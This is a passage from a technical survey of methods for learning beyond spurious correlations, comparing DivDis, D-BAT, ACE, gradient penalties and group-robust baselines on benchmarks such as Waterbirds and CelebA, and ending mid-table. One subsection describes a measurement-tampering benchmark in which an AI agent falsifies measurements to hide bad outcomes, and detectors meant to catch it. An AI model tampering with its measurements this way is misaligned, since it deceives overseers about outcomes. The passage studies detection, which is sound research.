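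Pagliardini and colleagues also tried two earlier methods on the dominoes with two digits. One looks for an unbiased subnetwork inside a trained network, and the other trains two classifiers on shared features and pushes their weights apart. Neither learned to use the intended digit. Pagliardini and colleagues think the subnetwork method failed because ordinary training ignores the harder digit completely, so no useful subnetwork exists. But Kirichenko and colleagues recovered a second digit from the internal features of a network that had trained on completely correlated dominoes. The two teams may have used networks that differ in this respect.

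### Four-feature collages

Collages, with their four predictive tiles, test whether a method can find more than the two features of a domino.

The original method for collages uses no unlabeled data. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train many models at once and compare their input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its top score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For each pair of models and each training image, the loss includes the dot product of the two gradients:

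$$\delta = \nabla g_1(x)\cdot\nabla g_2(x)$$

If one model uses only the digit tile and the other only the clothing tile, their gradients are nonzero in different places and $\delta$ is zero. All the models still give nearly the same answers on the training images, since the labels fix those, but their answers diverge on images further away. (Lee and colleagues list this among the methods that use unlabeled target data, but the penalty needs only the training images.)

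The table gives the best accuracy that any model or head reached on each tile, in percent. The upper bounds come from training the same small network on collages where only that tile predicts the label. The spreads are standard deviations over five runs, and Lee and colleagues give none for DivDis.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |
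| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 ± 0.5 | 82.1 ± 6.0 | 59.6 ± 4.0 | 55.8 ± 1.9 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 96.6 ± 1.2 | 72.1 ± 10.3 | 64.6 ± 4.0 | 58.4 ± 1.4 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8 ± 0.8 | 84.7 ± 4.0 | 71.7 ± 1.1 | 61.7 ± 1.2 |

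These figures are for the best model on each tile, chosen using the test set itself. Teney and colleagues defend this as a measure of what the best possible selection could achieve. Picking the maximum doesn't produce high scores by chance, since the best of 32 ordinary models still scores only 50.1% on the CIFAR-10 tile.

By that standard, DivDis's 53.4% on CIFAR-10 with four heads is probably a real but small effect. It is 18% of the way from guessing to the upper bound, while the gradient penalty gets 45% of the way with 16 models and 63% with 96. DivDis does much better on the house numbers (SVHN) and the clothing, where four heads get about 60% of the way.

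The two-head row has an odd feature. DivDis beats guessing clearly on three tiles with only two heads. A head that follows the digit 98% of the time can't score much above 50% on the other tests, so the other head must account for both the house numbers and the clothing. It would then be using a mixture of features, which is what one would expect when there are fewer heads than features. (The figures could also be averages over runs in which that head settled on different tiles.)

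Lee and colleagues conclude that four heads are competitive with up to 16 separate models. Averaged over the four tiles, DivDis scores 73.5%, against 73.7% for 8 models and 72.9% for 16. But the score for 16 models depends heavily on the SVHN column, where accuracy fell by 10 points between 8 and 16 models. Teney and colleagues attribute that drop to noise. The comparison is also uneven because DivDis had unlabeled collages with independent tiles and the gradient penalty did not.

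DivDis needs far fewer parameters per classifier. The counts that Lee and colleagues list imply that each extra head adds 34 weights, while each separate model has 3,394. When they had 16 or 32 networks share every layer except the last, the networks trained with the gradient penalty learned only the digit, and accuracy on every other tile stayed within one percentage point of chance.

They then re-implemented the gradient penalty and ran it on the original collages and on larger ones of 32 by 32 pixels.

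| Method | Image size | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 16 × 16 | 99.5 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 50.9 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 16 × 16 | 99.7 | 86.3 | 65.9 | 60.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 32 × 32 | 99.5 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| Gradient penalty, 16 models | 32 × 32 | 99.8 | 49.6 | 52.0 | 49.7 |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 32 × 32 | 97.6 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 51.7 |
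| DivDis, 4 heads | 32 × 32 | 96.5 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 52.7 |

At the original size, the re-implementation scores 12 points lower than the published result on SVHN with 8 models and 14 points higher with 16. With 16 models it averages 78.2% over the four tiles, about what Teney and colleagues reached with 96 and well above the 73.5% for DivDis. So the claim that four heads match 16 models is true of the published scores but not of Lee and colleagues' own rerun. They acknowledge that the gradient penalty beats DivDis on the original collages when it has up to 96 models.

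At the larger size, the gradient penalty finds only the digit, while DivDis scores about the same as before. Lee and colleagues suggest that comparing gradients over the input is sensitive to the number of input dimensions. Pagliardini and colleagues offer a compatible explanation. When they tested the penalty on dominoes with two digits, using two classifiers, they found no setting that learned the harder digit without losing accuracy elsewhere. They think two networks can have orthogonal gradients in many ways while still encoding the same information. For example, one model could use the left half of a digit and another the right half, and a larger tile offers more such splits. The failure may also be partly due to tuning, since a new image size would normally require a new search for the penalty weight, and Lee and colleagues don't report one.

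Larger collages didn't improve DivDis's score on the photographs either. It scored 53.4% on CIFAR-10 with the small collages and 52.7% with the large ones, so the detail lost in the small images probably isn't what limits its score.

### Ensembles that disagree on generated images

Unlabeled images in which the features disagree can be expensive or impossible to collect. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) generate them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set.

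The diffusion model trains on images whose features are completely correlated, and training stops early. With very little training, it produces images unlike the real ones, and with a great deal, it reproduces only the combinations in its training set. In between, it generates recognizable images with new combinations, such as a young girl when every child in the training faces was male. An ensemble of 100 classifiers (ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network) is then trained to classify the real images and to disagree on 3,000 generated ones.

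The team used three datasets. ColorDSprites has drawn shapes that vary in color, orientation, scale and shape. UTKFace has faces labeled by ethnicity, gender and age. The CelebA version uses two features, pale skin and oval face. In each dataset, all the listed features fit the training labels equally well. The team tried five disagreement losses, including one they adapted from DivDis's mutual information loss.

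They report how many of the 100 models stopped relying mainly on the easiest feature. A model counts as relying mainly on whichever feature gives it the highest accuracy when that feature alone determines the test labels.

| Dataset and easiest feature | No disagreement loss | Real images, best loss | Generated images, best loss | Real images, mutual information | Generated images, mutual information |
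|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites, color | 0 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 6 |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 0 | 38 | 23 | 6 | 2 |
| CelebA, pale skin | 0 | 14 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Generated images push some models away from the shortcut, but they are weaker than real ones on every dataset. The gap looks smaller on the paper's summary measures of diversity, where ensembles that used generated images nearly always came within 5% of those that used real ones. In every run with generated images, at least 77 of the 100 models still relied on the shortcut, and finding the others would require labels. So the results for the ensemble as a whole don't support Scimeca and colleagues' claim that their method is sufficient to remove dependence on the shortcut without extra supervision.

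The models that changed may also be poor. On held-out images in which all the features agree, average accuracy on CelebA fell from 85.7% to 65.0% under the loss that changed the most models when used with generated images. It fell from 92.0% to 81.6% on UTKFace and from 100% to about 78% on ColorDSprites. A model that no longer fits the source labels is not a useful second hypothesis. Accuracy on the other features rose only slightly, by about 0.5 to 8 points on average.

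### Features in separate parts of the picture

In dominoes and collages, each feature stays in its own block of pixels, so a classifier can switch features by giving weight to a different block. Features in photographs are rarely separated this way. A bird can appear anywhere in front of its background, and different features of a face can occupy the same pixels.

This layout helps the gradient penalty most directly, because two models that use different tiles automatically have orthogonal gradients. For photographs, Teney and colleagues apply the penalty to the features of a pretrained network that has already averaged over positions, which removes the spatial separation. The penalty can still help there. In a dataset of people doing six activities, with different surroundings in training and testing, the best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. The same method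 found only one feature in the larger collages, so a failure on constructed images doesn't rule out a modest gain on photographs.

DivDis and D-BAT compare only the classifiers' outputs, so the position of the features doesn't enter their losses, though it still affects how easily the network can learn each feature on its own. Scimeca and colleagues note that comparing outputs should have an advantage when features occupy the same area. Colored MNIST gives some support, since color and shape share the same pixels and D-BAT still reached 90%. But color is unusually easy to separate from shape. Teney and colleagues avoided the original two-class version because its color only determines which channel of the image stores the digit, which they compare to working with symbols.

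ColorDSprites is harder, with four features in one small object. At most 16 of 100 models relied on something other than color, perhaps partly because the features overlap. However, 100 models can't each rely on a different feature when there are only four, and a diversify-then-disambiguate method needs only one good model.

A success on dominoes therefore shows that a network can learn the harder feature when the features are already separate in the input and the unlabeled data contain both matched and mismatched pairs. It doesn't show that the method can separate overlapping features. Even separate tiles aren't always enough. On the collages, which have four features, DivDis with four heads barely used the CIFAR-10 tile.

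## Scores on fully correlated Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Most published worst-group scores on fully correlated photographs and text come from Lee and colleagues, who ran DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, MultiNLI-CC and their four CelebA-CC datasets. They used DivDis's usual two heads and 16 target labels, and set the weight on the mutual information loss to 10 for images and 1,000 for text.

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with ERM, JTT and Group DRO, which used the same source data but no unlabeled data. They call the comparison naive and expected all three to fail, because these methods were not designed for complete correlation.

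### Waterbirds-CC and MultiNLI-CC

The scores are in percent. The paper doesn't define the ± values or give the number of runs behind them.

| Method | Waterbirds-CC, worst group | Waterbirds-CC, average | MultiNLI-CC, worst group | MultiNLI-CC, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| ERM | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 60.5 ± 1.6 | 22.8 ± 2.5 | 53.2 ± 1.5 |
| JTT | 26.5 ± 1.4 | 44.6 ± 1.9 | 40.5 ± 2.3 | 80.0 ± 4.0 |
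| Group DRO | 47.1 ± 8.9 | 55.6 ± 4.8 | 39.8 ± 1.4 | 79.1 ± 3.4 |
| DivDis, no balance term | 77.5 ± 4.7 | 87.2 ± 0.8 | 67.6 ± 4.0 | 80.3 ± 0.6 |
| DivDis | 82.4 ± 1.9 | 87.6 ± 1.4 | 71.5 ± 2.5 | 79.9 ± 1.2 |

DivDis scores 35 points higher than the best of the three baselines on Waterbirds-CC and 31 points higher on MultiNLI-CC. On Waterbirds-CC, all three baselines do worse than random guessing on their worst group.

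This lead doesn't appear in the MultiNLI-CC averages, where JTT, Group DRO and DivDis all score about 80%. Small groups barely affect an average, and the smallest of the six groups in the original MultiNLI data (entailment with a negation word) has 1,521 of 206,175 examples.

For Waterbirds-CC, the average does help to show which feature the chosen head uses. Half of the test images are matched, meaning that the bird appears on its usual background. Let $a$ be the average accuracy, $w$ the worst-group accuracy and $M$ the accuracy on matched images. Accuracy on the mismatched images is at least $w$, so

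$$M \le 2a - w$$

For DivDis this gives 2 × 87.6 − 82.4 = 92.8. The chosen head is therefore at most about 10 points better on matched images than on mismatched ones, so it must rely mainly on the bird. A perfect score isn't a realistic target, since a network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on backgrounds that carried no information reached 91.9% in its worst group. DivDis is about 9 points below that, though the comparison is rough because the two teams trained differently.

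The balance term, which stops a head from giving every target example the same label, adds 5 points on Waterbirds-CC and 4 on MultiNLI-CC. These gains are about as large as the spreads, so most of DivDis's lead comes from the mutual information loss. The term works without an accurate guess of the label distribution. When Lee and colleagues varied the expected share of one class on ordinary Waterbirds, even a value of 0.1 gave a worst-group accuracy close to 80%.

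### Why reweighting fails

JTT has nothing useful to repeat when the training set contains no minority examples. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that if its first model classifies every training image correctly by the background, the second model trains on the same data as the first. They make the same objection to Learning from Failure, which trains a biased network alongside a second one and gives examples that contradict the bias more weight in training the second.

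Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst group, but in Waterbirds-CC every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. Each group is a whole class, so the objective becomes

$$\max\big(L_{\text{landbird}},\; L_{\text{waterbird}}\big)$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on one kind of bird. Group DRO can then only balance the classes, by giving more weight to the 1,057 waterbirds when their loss is higher than that of the 3,498 landbirds. The background classifier still brings both losses to zero.

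Group DRO still scores 40 points above ERM on Waterbirds-CC, and JTT nearly 20 points above. But the inequality suggests that neither method learned to classify by the bird. $M$ is at most 2 × 55.6 − 47.1 = 64.1% for Group DRO and at most 62.7% for JTT, so both models misclassify more than a third of the test images that look just like their training data. A normally trained network would get most of these images right.

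These baselines probably scored higher than ERM because they had learned less. A coin flip scores 50% in every group, while a perfect background classifier scores 0% in its worst group, so choosing training settings by worst-group accuracy would favor a model that is close to guessing. Lee and colleagues don't list the settings they used for these baselines, so this explanation is uncertain. Still, a worst-group score of 47.1 with an average of 55.6 is too close to guessing to count as partial robustness.

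ERM shows the expected dependence on the background. If it classified every matched image correctly, its average of 60.5% would mean it got 21% of the mismatched ones right. The Waterbirds validation set has 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land, according to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on generating images to counter spurious correlations. If the test set has the same proportions and waterbirds on land are the worst group, at 7%, then ERM gets about 25% of landbirds on water right. ERM would then label birds mostly by background, with some preference for the more common class.

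Class balancing may explain more of the result on MultiNLI-CC, where Group DRO and JTT raise the average from 53% to about 80%. If the training set keeps only contradictions with a negation word, they are a small class, and a model trained the ordinary way will tend to do poorly on them. JTT's first model would then make many of its errors on that class. But balancing doesn't help a model recognize a contradiction without a negation word, and both methods still score near 40% on their worst group.

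### Four pairs of CelebA attributes

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the four CelebA-CC datasets, with the label first in each heading and the shortcut second.

| Method | Open mouth / lipstick | Attractive / smiling | Wavy hair / high cheekbones | Heavy makeup / big lips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.0 ± 5.8 | 41.1 ± 2.6 | 71.9 ± 2.6 | 23.0 ± 1.4 |
| JTT, as printed beside Waterbirds-CC | 51.2 ± 5.4 | 59.8 ± 1.1 | – | – |
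| JTT, as printed with the four pairs | 26.5 ± 1.4 | 51.2 ± 5.4 | 34.0 ± 10.2 | 49.3 ± 8.2 |
| Group DRO | 59.3 ± 2.6 | 61.3 ± 2.3 | 83.7 ± 0.8 | 21.7 ± 1.5 |
| DivDis, no balance term | 85.9 ± 1.0 | 69.3 ± 1.9 | 62.0 ± 2.6 | 67.4 ± 1.8 |
| DivDis | 85.6 ± 1.1 | 68.5 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | 73.5 ± 2.6 |

DivDis beats the best baseline by 26 points on open mouth, 24 on heavy makeup and 7 on attractive. On wavy hair it loses to Group DRO by almost 17 points and to ERM by 5. Lee and colleagues' table comparing results on Waterbirds-CC, CelebA and MultiNLI-CC includes only the open-mouth and attractive pairs from CelebA, so it doesn't show this loss. Averaged over all four pairs, DivDis scores 73.7%, Group DRO 56.5% and ERM 48.3%.

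There are two JTT rows because Lee and colleagues report JTT's CelebA scores in two tables that disagree. In the four-pair table, the open-mouth entry (44.6% average, 26.5% worst group) is identical to the other table's Waterbirds-CC entry, including the spreads, and the entry for attractive is identical to the other table's entry for open mouth. Someone probably copied the row starting one column too early. The version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2023 has the same mismatch.

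The table that includes Waterbirds-CC is more likely to be right. It gives JTT an average of 71.4% on open mouth, close to ERM's 70.9% and Group DRO's 71.6%. The alternative figure, 44.6%, would be worse than guessing on a task where the other methods do fairly well. The wavy-hair and heavy-makeup scores appear only once, so they can't be checked against another table. If they continued the shift, the wavy-hair entry would be 59.8 instead of 34.0. The better JTT scores to quote are 51.2 for open mouth and 59.8 for attractive. DivDis beats JTT on both pairs with either table's scores, but these scores reduce its lead on attractive from 17 points to 9.

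ERM's worst-group accuracy measures roughly how much an ordinary network depends on the shortcut. On heavy makeup, ERM scores 23.0 and DivDis gains 50 points over it. On attractive and open mouth, ERM scores 41.1 and 57.0, and DivDis gains 27 and 29 points. Wavy hair is the pair DivDis loses. ERM already scores 71.9 there, so it evidently uses the hair for most faces, and DivDis has little to correct. Four pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the way the method works.

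DivDis may also do harm in such a case, because it trains both heads together and the disagreement loss can push both away from the ordinary solution, even when that solution is good. Pagliardini and colleagues saw this on a toy problem when they trained D-BAT's models together. Partly for this reason, they advise training the models one after the other, which keeps the simplest classifier, since it is still useful when nobody knows which feature is spurious.

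A DivDis user could get the same protection by training an ERM model as well and adding it to the candidates before spending the 16 labels. On wavy hair, choosing that model would have given about 72% instead of 67%. It would still have been well behind Group DRO, whose 83.7% suggests that imbalance between the classes was part of the problem. (The balance term also helped DivDis here, by 5 points.)

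None of these figures can be compared with results for the usual CelebA task of hair color and gender, and results for that task also depend on the test set. In *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026), the training set is completely correlated and the test set is balanced over both attributes. Blond men therefore count for far more in its average than in the target data of Daniels and colleagues, where they are about 1% of the images.

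### Two-member ensembles without the disagreement loss

Unlike ERM, DivDis uses a second head, unlabeled data and 16 target labels. Lee and colleagues tested three alternatives on Waterbirds-CC, each with two heads or two models, to find out which of these differences matter.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8 ± 1.0 |
| Ordinary ensemble, then selection with target labels | 36.0 ± 1.2 |
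| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4 ± 1.6 |
| DivDis | 82.4 ± 1.9 |

In the ordinary ensemble, using the 16 labels to select a model adds only 1.2 points, about the size of the spread, because both models rely on the background. So the labels can account for DivDis's score only if the diversify stage has first produced a head that uses the bird.

The gradient penalty does no better than the ordinary ensemble here. This is limited evidence against the penalty, because Lee and colleagues trained only two models, whereas Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 on collages. But the result shows that the penalty can't match DivDis at the same ensemble size.

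These three controls also cast doubt on the ERM baseline. ERM scored 7.0% on Waterbirds-CC, yet an ensemble of two ordinarily trained models scored 34.8%. Combining two models that make the same mistakes shouldn't add 28 points. All three controls are close to the 38.4% that Kirichenko and colleagues measured for a single ordinary network under complete correlation. The ERM run probably used different training settings from the ensembles. The gain from DivDis is then between 46 and 75 points, depending on which ordinary model is the baseline, and the lower end is the safer figure to quote.

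The controls don't test whether unlabeled target data would help without the disagreement loss, but the chest X-ray experiment does. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with pseudo-labeling, in which a network labels the unlabeled images and then trains on those labels. They measured AUC, here the probability that the classifier ranks a random patient with a collapsed lung and no drain above a random patient without a collapsed lung. ERM scored 0.717, pseudo-labeling 0.721 and DivDis 0.737.

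The unlabeled images alone added almost nothing to the score on the X-rays, and disagreement added a little more. The total gain was 0.02, far smaller than on Waterbirds-CC. The correlation between drain and disease is incomplete, so relying on the drain lowers ERM's score less.

### D-BAT on ordinary Waterbirds

The Waterbirds scores of Pagliardini and colleagues are for the standard version, with its minority images. They are average test accuracies, over three runs.

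| | ERM | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 88.7 ± 0.2 |
| Ensemble of two | 85.8 ± 0.4 | 87.5 ± 0.0 |

D-BAT gains 2.7 points as a single model and 1.7 as an ensemble. The ensemble is worse than its best member, which would be expected if its first model, trained in the ordinary way, pulls the combined prediction back toward the background. In a plot of larger ensembles of up to five models, D-BAT stays clearly ahead of ordinary ensembles.

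D-BAT's worst-group score can't be inferred from its average of 88.7%. *SAGE* reports that waterbirds on land make up 133 of the 1,199 validation images (11.1%), and the test set comes from the same distribution. A classifier that got all of them wrong and everything else right would still average 88.9%, although no real network behaves that way.

Daniels and colleagues supply one from their own runs of all three methods on ordinary Waterbirds. They trained first with bird labels only, then again with background labels as well, so that one head learned the bird and the other the background. They used labeled test data to match heads to features.

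| Method | Average, bird labels only | Worst group, bird labels only | Average, both labels | Worst group, both labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 89.6 ± 0.8 | 50.3 ± 5.4 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 91.7 ± 1.4 | 66.9 ± 3.2 |
| ACE, assumed mix rate 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 87.9 ± 0.7 | 54.3 ± 8.8 |
| ACE, assumed mix rate 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 92.5 ± 0.9 | 75.6 ± 7.0 |

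The two teams' ERM scores are within about a point of each other, but their D-BAT scores differ by 28 points. The most likely cause is the weight of the disagreement penalty. Pagliardini and colleagues chose a weight of 0.0001 using labeled validation images from the target distribution. Daniels and colleagues chose 0.15 without target labels, which is 1,500 times as large if both teams scale the loss in the same way. They also trained for 5 epochs (passes through the training data), while Pagliardini and colleagues trained for 300.

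A heavy penalty is especially harmful on ordinary Waterbirds. An ERM model classifies about 85% of the test images correctly, so a second model that disagreed with it on every image would be right on only 15%. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that strong disagreement can force the second model into errors when the first generalizes well. With background labels, D-BAT's average recovers to 89.6%. Daniels and colleagues think the first model then learns the background more cleanly, which gives the second model something specific to disagree with. But Group DRO also needs background labels for the whole training set, so a user who has them on ordinary Waterbirds could run it instead.

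Daniels and colleagues describe ACE's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher than that of DivDis in their text, but as comparable in their table caption. The caption is the better description, because with bird labels only, the gap is 3 points and the spread for DivDis is 8. ACE's clear advantage was in the head that learned the background, which scored 90.7% against 72.9% for DivDis.

DivDis scores 67.7% here, where it has 240 minority images to learn from, and 82.4% in the paper by Lee and colleagues, where it has none. The score is lower on the easier dataset, so the differences in training and tuning must matter more than the minority images. Daniels and colleagues use their own completely correlated versions of the three benchmarks, but they mainly report average accuracy on both features as the mix rate changes, which can't be compared with either figure.

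### ACE on measurement tampering

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a problem from AI oversight, in which a language model has to tell real good outcomes from faked ones. An AI agent acts, and several measurements report whether the outcome was good. On trusted data the measurements are always accurate, so good outcomes and good measurements are completely correlated. On untrusted data the agent may have tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome, and about 10% of the cases are such fakes. ACE used the trusted data as its source and the untrusted data, without measurements, as its unlabeled target. Since an agent has no reason to fake a good outcome, the heads had to disagree in only one direction. The score was AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random real success above a random fake. Across eight runs on each of two datasets, the best method was a classifier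 trained to detect evidence of tampering, which scored 0.985 on Diamond in a Vault and 0.961 on Generated Stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on Diamond in a Vault and was further behind on Generated Stories, but beat DivDis and the other baselines on both. ACE's assumed mix rate of 0.1 matched the true share of fakes, which favors ACE. However, the best method uses the separate measurements and ACE doesn't, so ACE might still work against an agent that never leaves traces of a failed attempt. Baseline scores also vary between papers. The benchmark's creators had reported only 0.95 and 0.86 for the same winning method.

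## Comparing fairly with group-robust methods

On ordinary Waterbirds, JTT and DivDis both reach a worst-group accuracy of about 86%. JTT needed group labels on a validation set, and DivDis needed unlabeled images in which half the birds stand in front of the wrong background. Which method is better depends partly on which of these is easier to collect.

### What each method was given

The table lists what each method used in its authors' experiments on Waterbirds. Some methods get their group labels from the standard validation set, which has 1,199 images with balanced backgrounds, and others use it as a source of unlabeled images.

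| Method | Source labels | Group labels in training | Group labels for tuning | Unlabeled target data with the correlation broken | Target labels for choosing a head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Yes | No | No | No | No head to choose |
| JTT | Yes | No | Yes | No | No head to choose |
| Group DRO | Yes | Yes, on every example | Yes | No | No head to choose |
| DFR | Yes | Only on the held-out set that refits the last layer | Yes | No | No head to choose |
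| DivDis | Yes | No | Optional | Yes | 16 |
| D-BAT | Yes | No | No, but class labels on the validation set | Yes | The same validation labels |
| ACE | Yes | No | No, but an assumed minimum mix rate | Yes | Labeled test data |

The number of labels in the last column varies widely. Pagliardini and colleagues picked D-BAT's penalty weight from six values by average validation accuracy. This required bird labels for all 1,199 validation images, 75 times as many as DivDis used to choose a head.

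Recent papers are inconsistent in how they report a method's use of group labels. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) marks JTT as using no group information, while *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists it as using group labels on the validation set, and both print the same JTT scores. The first paper's mark evidently refers to training only. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) is clearer, with separate marks for methods that use group labels for training, only for tuning, or not at all.

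Papers also differ in what they call the validation set. The standard one has 1,199 images, including 133 waterbirds on land. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a set of the same size that keeps the training set's 95% correlation and has only 13 waterbirds on land, so one mistake lowers that group's accuracy by 7.7 points. This makes choosing settings by worst-group accuracy much noisier. The set would also make poor unlabeled data for DivDis, because the background doesn't match the bird in only 5% of its images.

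Even the training images can differ between papers. Benoit and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues rebuilt Waterbirds from scratch, while Pagliardini and colleagues used the copy in WILDS, a public collection of benchmarks.

### Worst-group scores under two ways of tuning

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA with three methods that need no group labels in training: JTT, Learning from Failure, and CVaR DRO, which minimizes the loss on the hardest fraction of the training examples. Each method has two scores, both worst-group test accuracies in percent. One uses settings chosen by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and the other uses settings chosen by average accuracy.

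| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| DivDis | 81.0 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |

On Waterbirds, tuning without group labels lowers worst-group accuracy by 24 points for JTT and by less than 5 for DivDis. This difference is the basis for Lee and colleagues' claim that DivDis improves worst-group accuracy by over 15 points when the backgrounds are unlabeled. When both methods are tuned with group labels, JTT is a point ahead.

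On CelebA, DivDis scores 55.0 whether it is tuned with or without group labels. This beats JTT's 40.6 without group labels but is 26 points behind JTT with them. Lee and colleagues describe DivDis as more robust to the choice of settings on both datasets. That is true, but its CelebA score is mediocre with either kind of tuning.

They don't explain the low CelebA score, but the unlabeled data may be the reason. The DivDis loss is lowest when the two heads' predictions are independent. In the Waterbirds validation set, bird and background are independent, so a perfect bird head and a perfect background head would have zero mutual information. In the CelebA validation set, hair color and gender are not independent. *SAGE* lists the set as 8,535 non-blond women, 8,276 non-blond men, 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. A perfect hair head and a perfect gender head would have a mutual information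 of about 0.06 on these faces. To bring that to zero without changing the total numbers of blond people and men, the heads would have to label 6.5% of the images as blond men, when the true share is 0.9%. If Lee and colleagues used this set as their unlabeled data, as they did for the -CC datasets, the loss pushed the heads to mislabel faces in this way.

Lee and colleagues took the scores for the other three methods from the JTT paper instead of running the methods themselves, so "average accuracy" may not mean the same thing in every row. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) notes that papers commonly follow Sagawa and colleagues in weighting each group by its share of the training set. The published figures confirm that Sagawa and colleagues did this. Their ERM model scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.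 Every group makes up at least 11% of the test images, so the model's accuracy over all test images could not have exceeded 95.6%.

With these weights, 95% of the average comes from images on which the background gives the right answer, so tuning on it favors classifiers that use the background. Lee and colleagues describe their average as accuracy on labeled target data, where half of the images are mismatched. If the JTT paper used the weighted average, DivDis was tuned on a much more informative metric than JTT, and this accounts for part of the 18-point gap in that column. Tuning JTT on the plain average would show how large that part is.

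Lee and colleagues also argue that DivDis doesn't need target labels for tuning. When they varied the weights of the mutual information and balance terms on Waterbirds, average accuracy on held-out source data rose and fell together with average and worst-group accuracy on target data. A grid on CelebA showed the same pattern. But in ordinary Waterbirds, 5% of the source images are mismatched, so source accuracy gives some information about which feature a head uses. When the correlation is complete, source accuracy can still show that a weight is so large that the heads no longer fit the labels, but not which feature they use. The mutual information weight that Lee and colleagues used on MultiNLI-CC is 100 times the one they used for images, and a user with only source labels would have had no obvious way to find it.

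### Four target labels against 128

A fairer test also gives the competing methods labels from the target data. Lee and colleagues ran one on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. Each method received the completely correlated source data and $N$ labeled target examples, with $N$ equal to 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128, but used them differently:

- ERM trained on the source data with $N$ minority examples added.
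- DFR refitted its last layer on $N$ examples spread evenly over the groups.
- DivDis trained its two heads as usual and used the $N$ labels only to choose between them. In one version the labels went to the images on which the heads disagreed most, and in the other to random images.

DFR made much better use of the labels than ERM, and DivDis did better than both, even with random images. Lee and colleagues claim that DivDis with 4 labels outperforms ERM and DFR with 128.

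The claim is plausible because DivDis uses the labels only to choose between heads. Suppose one head always follows the bird and the other always follows the background. Half of the target images have mismatched birds and backgrounds, and one labeled image of this kind is enough to identify the right head. Four random images are all matched only one time in 16, and a coin flip then picks the right head half the time, so four labels are enough to choose correctly about 97% of the time. Real heads make mistakes, which lowers this figure.

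The task is harder for ERM because adding 128 minority images to the 4,555 images in Waterbirds-CC brings the minority share to only 2.7% of the training set. That is about half the share in ordinary Waterbirds, where ERM already has low worst-group accuracy. With $N = 4$, DFR must fit a classifier to one image per group.

The test favors ERM and DFR in one respect. ERM's extra images all contradict the shortcut, and DFR's are balanced across the groups, so someone has to know the shortcut to choose these images. DivDis with random images doesn't require that knowledge.

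The range of $N$, however, favors DivDis. Labels can't improve its heads, so its score levels off at the accuracy of the better head, about 82% on Waterbirds-CC. DFR can keep improving with more labels. At $N = 128$ it has 32 images from each group, while the standard Waterbirds validation set could supply 133. With group-balanced data from that set, DFR scores 92.9% on ordinary Waterbirds. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained under complete correlation had also learned a good deal about birds that the last layer could use. DFR might therefore overtake DivDis somewhere above 128 labels. The experiment stops too early to show where, which would matter to a team able to label 500 images.

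### Whether the baselines should see the unlabeled images

DivDis with 4 labels also trains on 1,199 unlabeled images, which the baselines in this test don't use. The same objection applies to ordinary Waterbirds, where DivDis trains on 599 unlabeled mismatched images, while JTT can reweight only the 240 mismatched images in the labeled training set.

Lee and colleagues reply that the labels for choosing a head give DivDis no information that earlier methods lacked, because JTT and Learning from Failure also use labeled target data for tuning. The reply is a good one for those labels, since JTT's 86.7% depends on class and group labels for the whole validation set, while DivDis uses 16 class labels to choose its head.

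But the reply doesn't cover the diversify stage. JTT uses the validation images only to compare finished models, so they affect the result through just a few scores. DivDis updates its network on these images at every training step, and its loss depends on the correlation being broken in those images.

Lee and colleagues make one comparison in which the other methods also use unlabeled data, on the tumor images of Camelyon17. The results are average accuracies, in percent, at a hospital absent from the labeled data.

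| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
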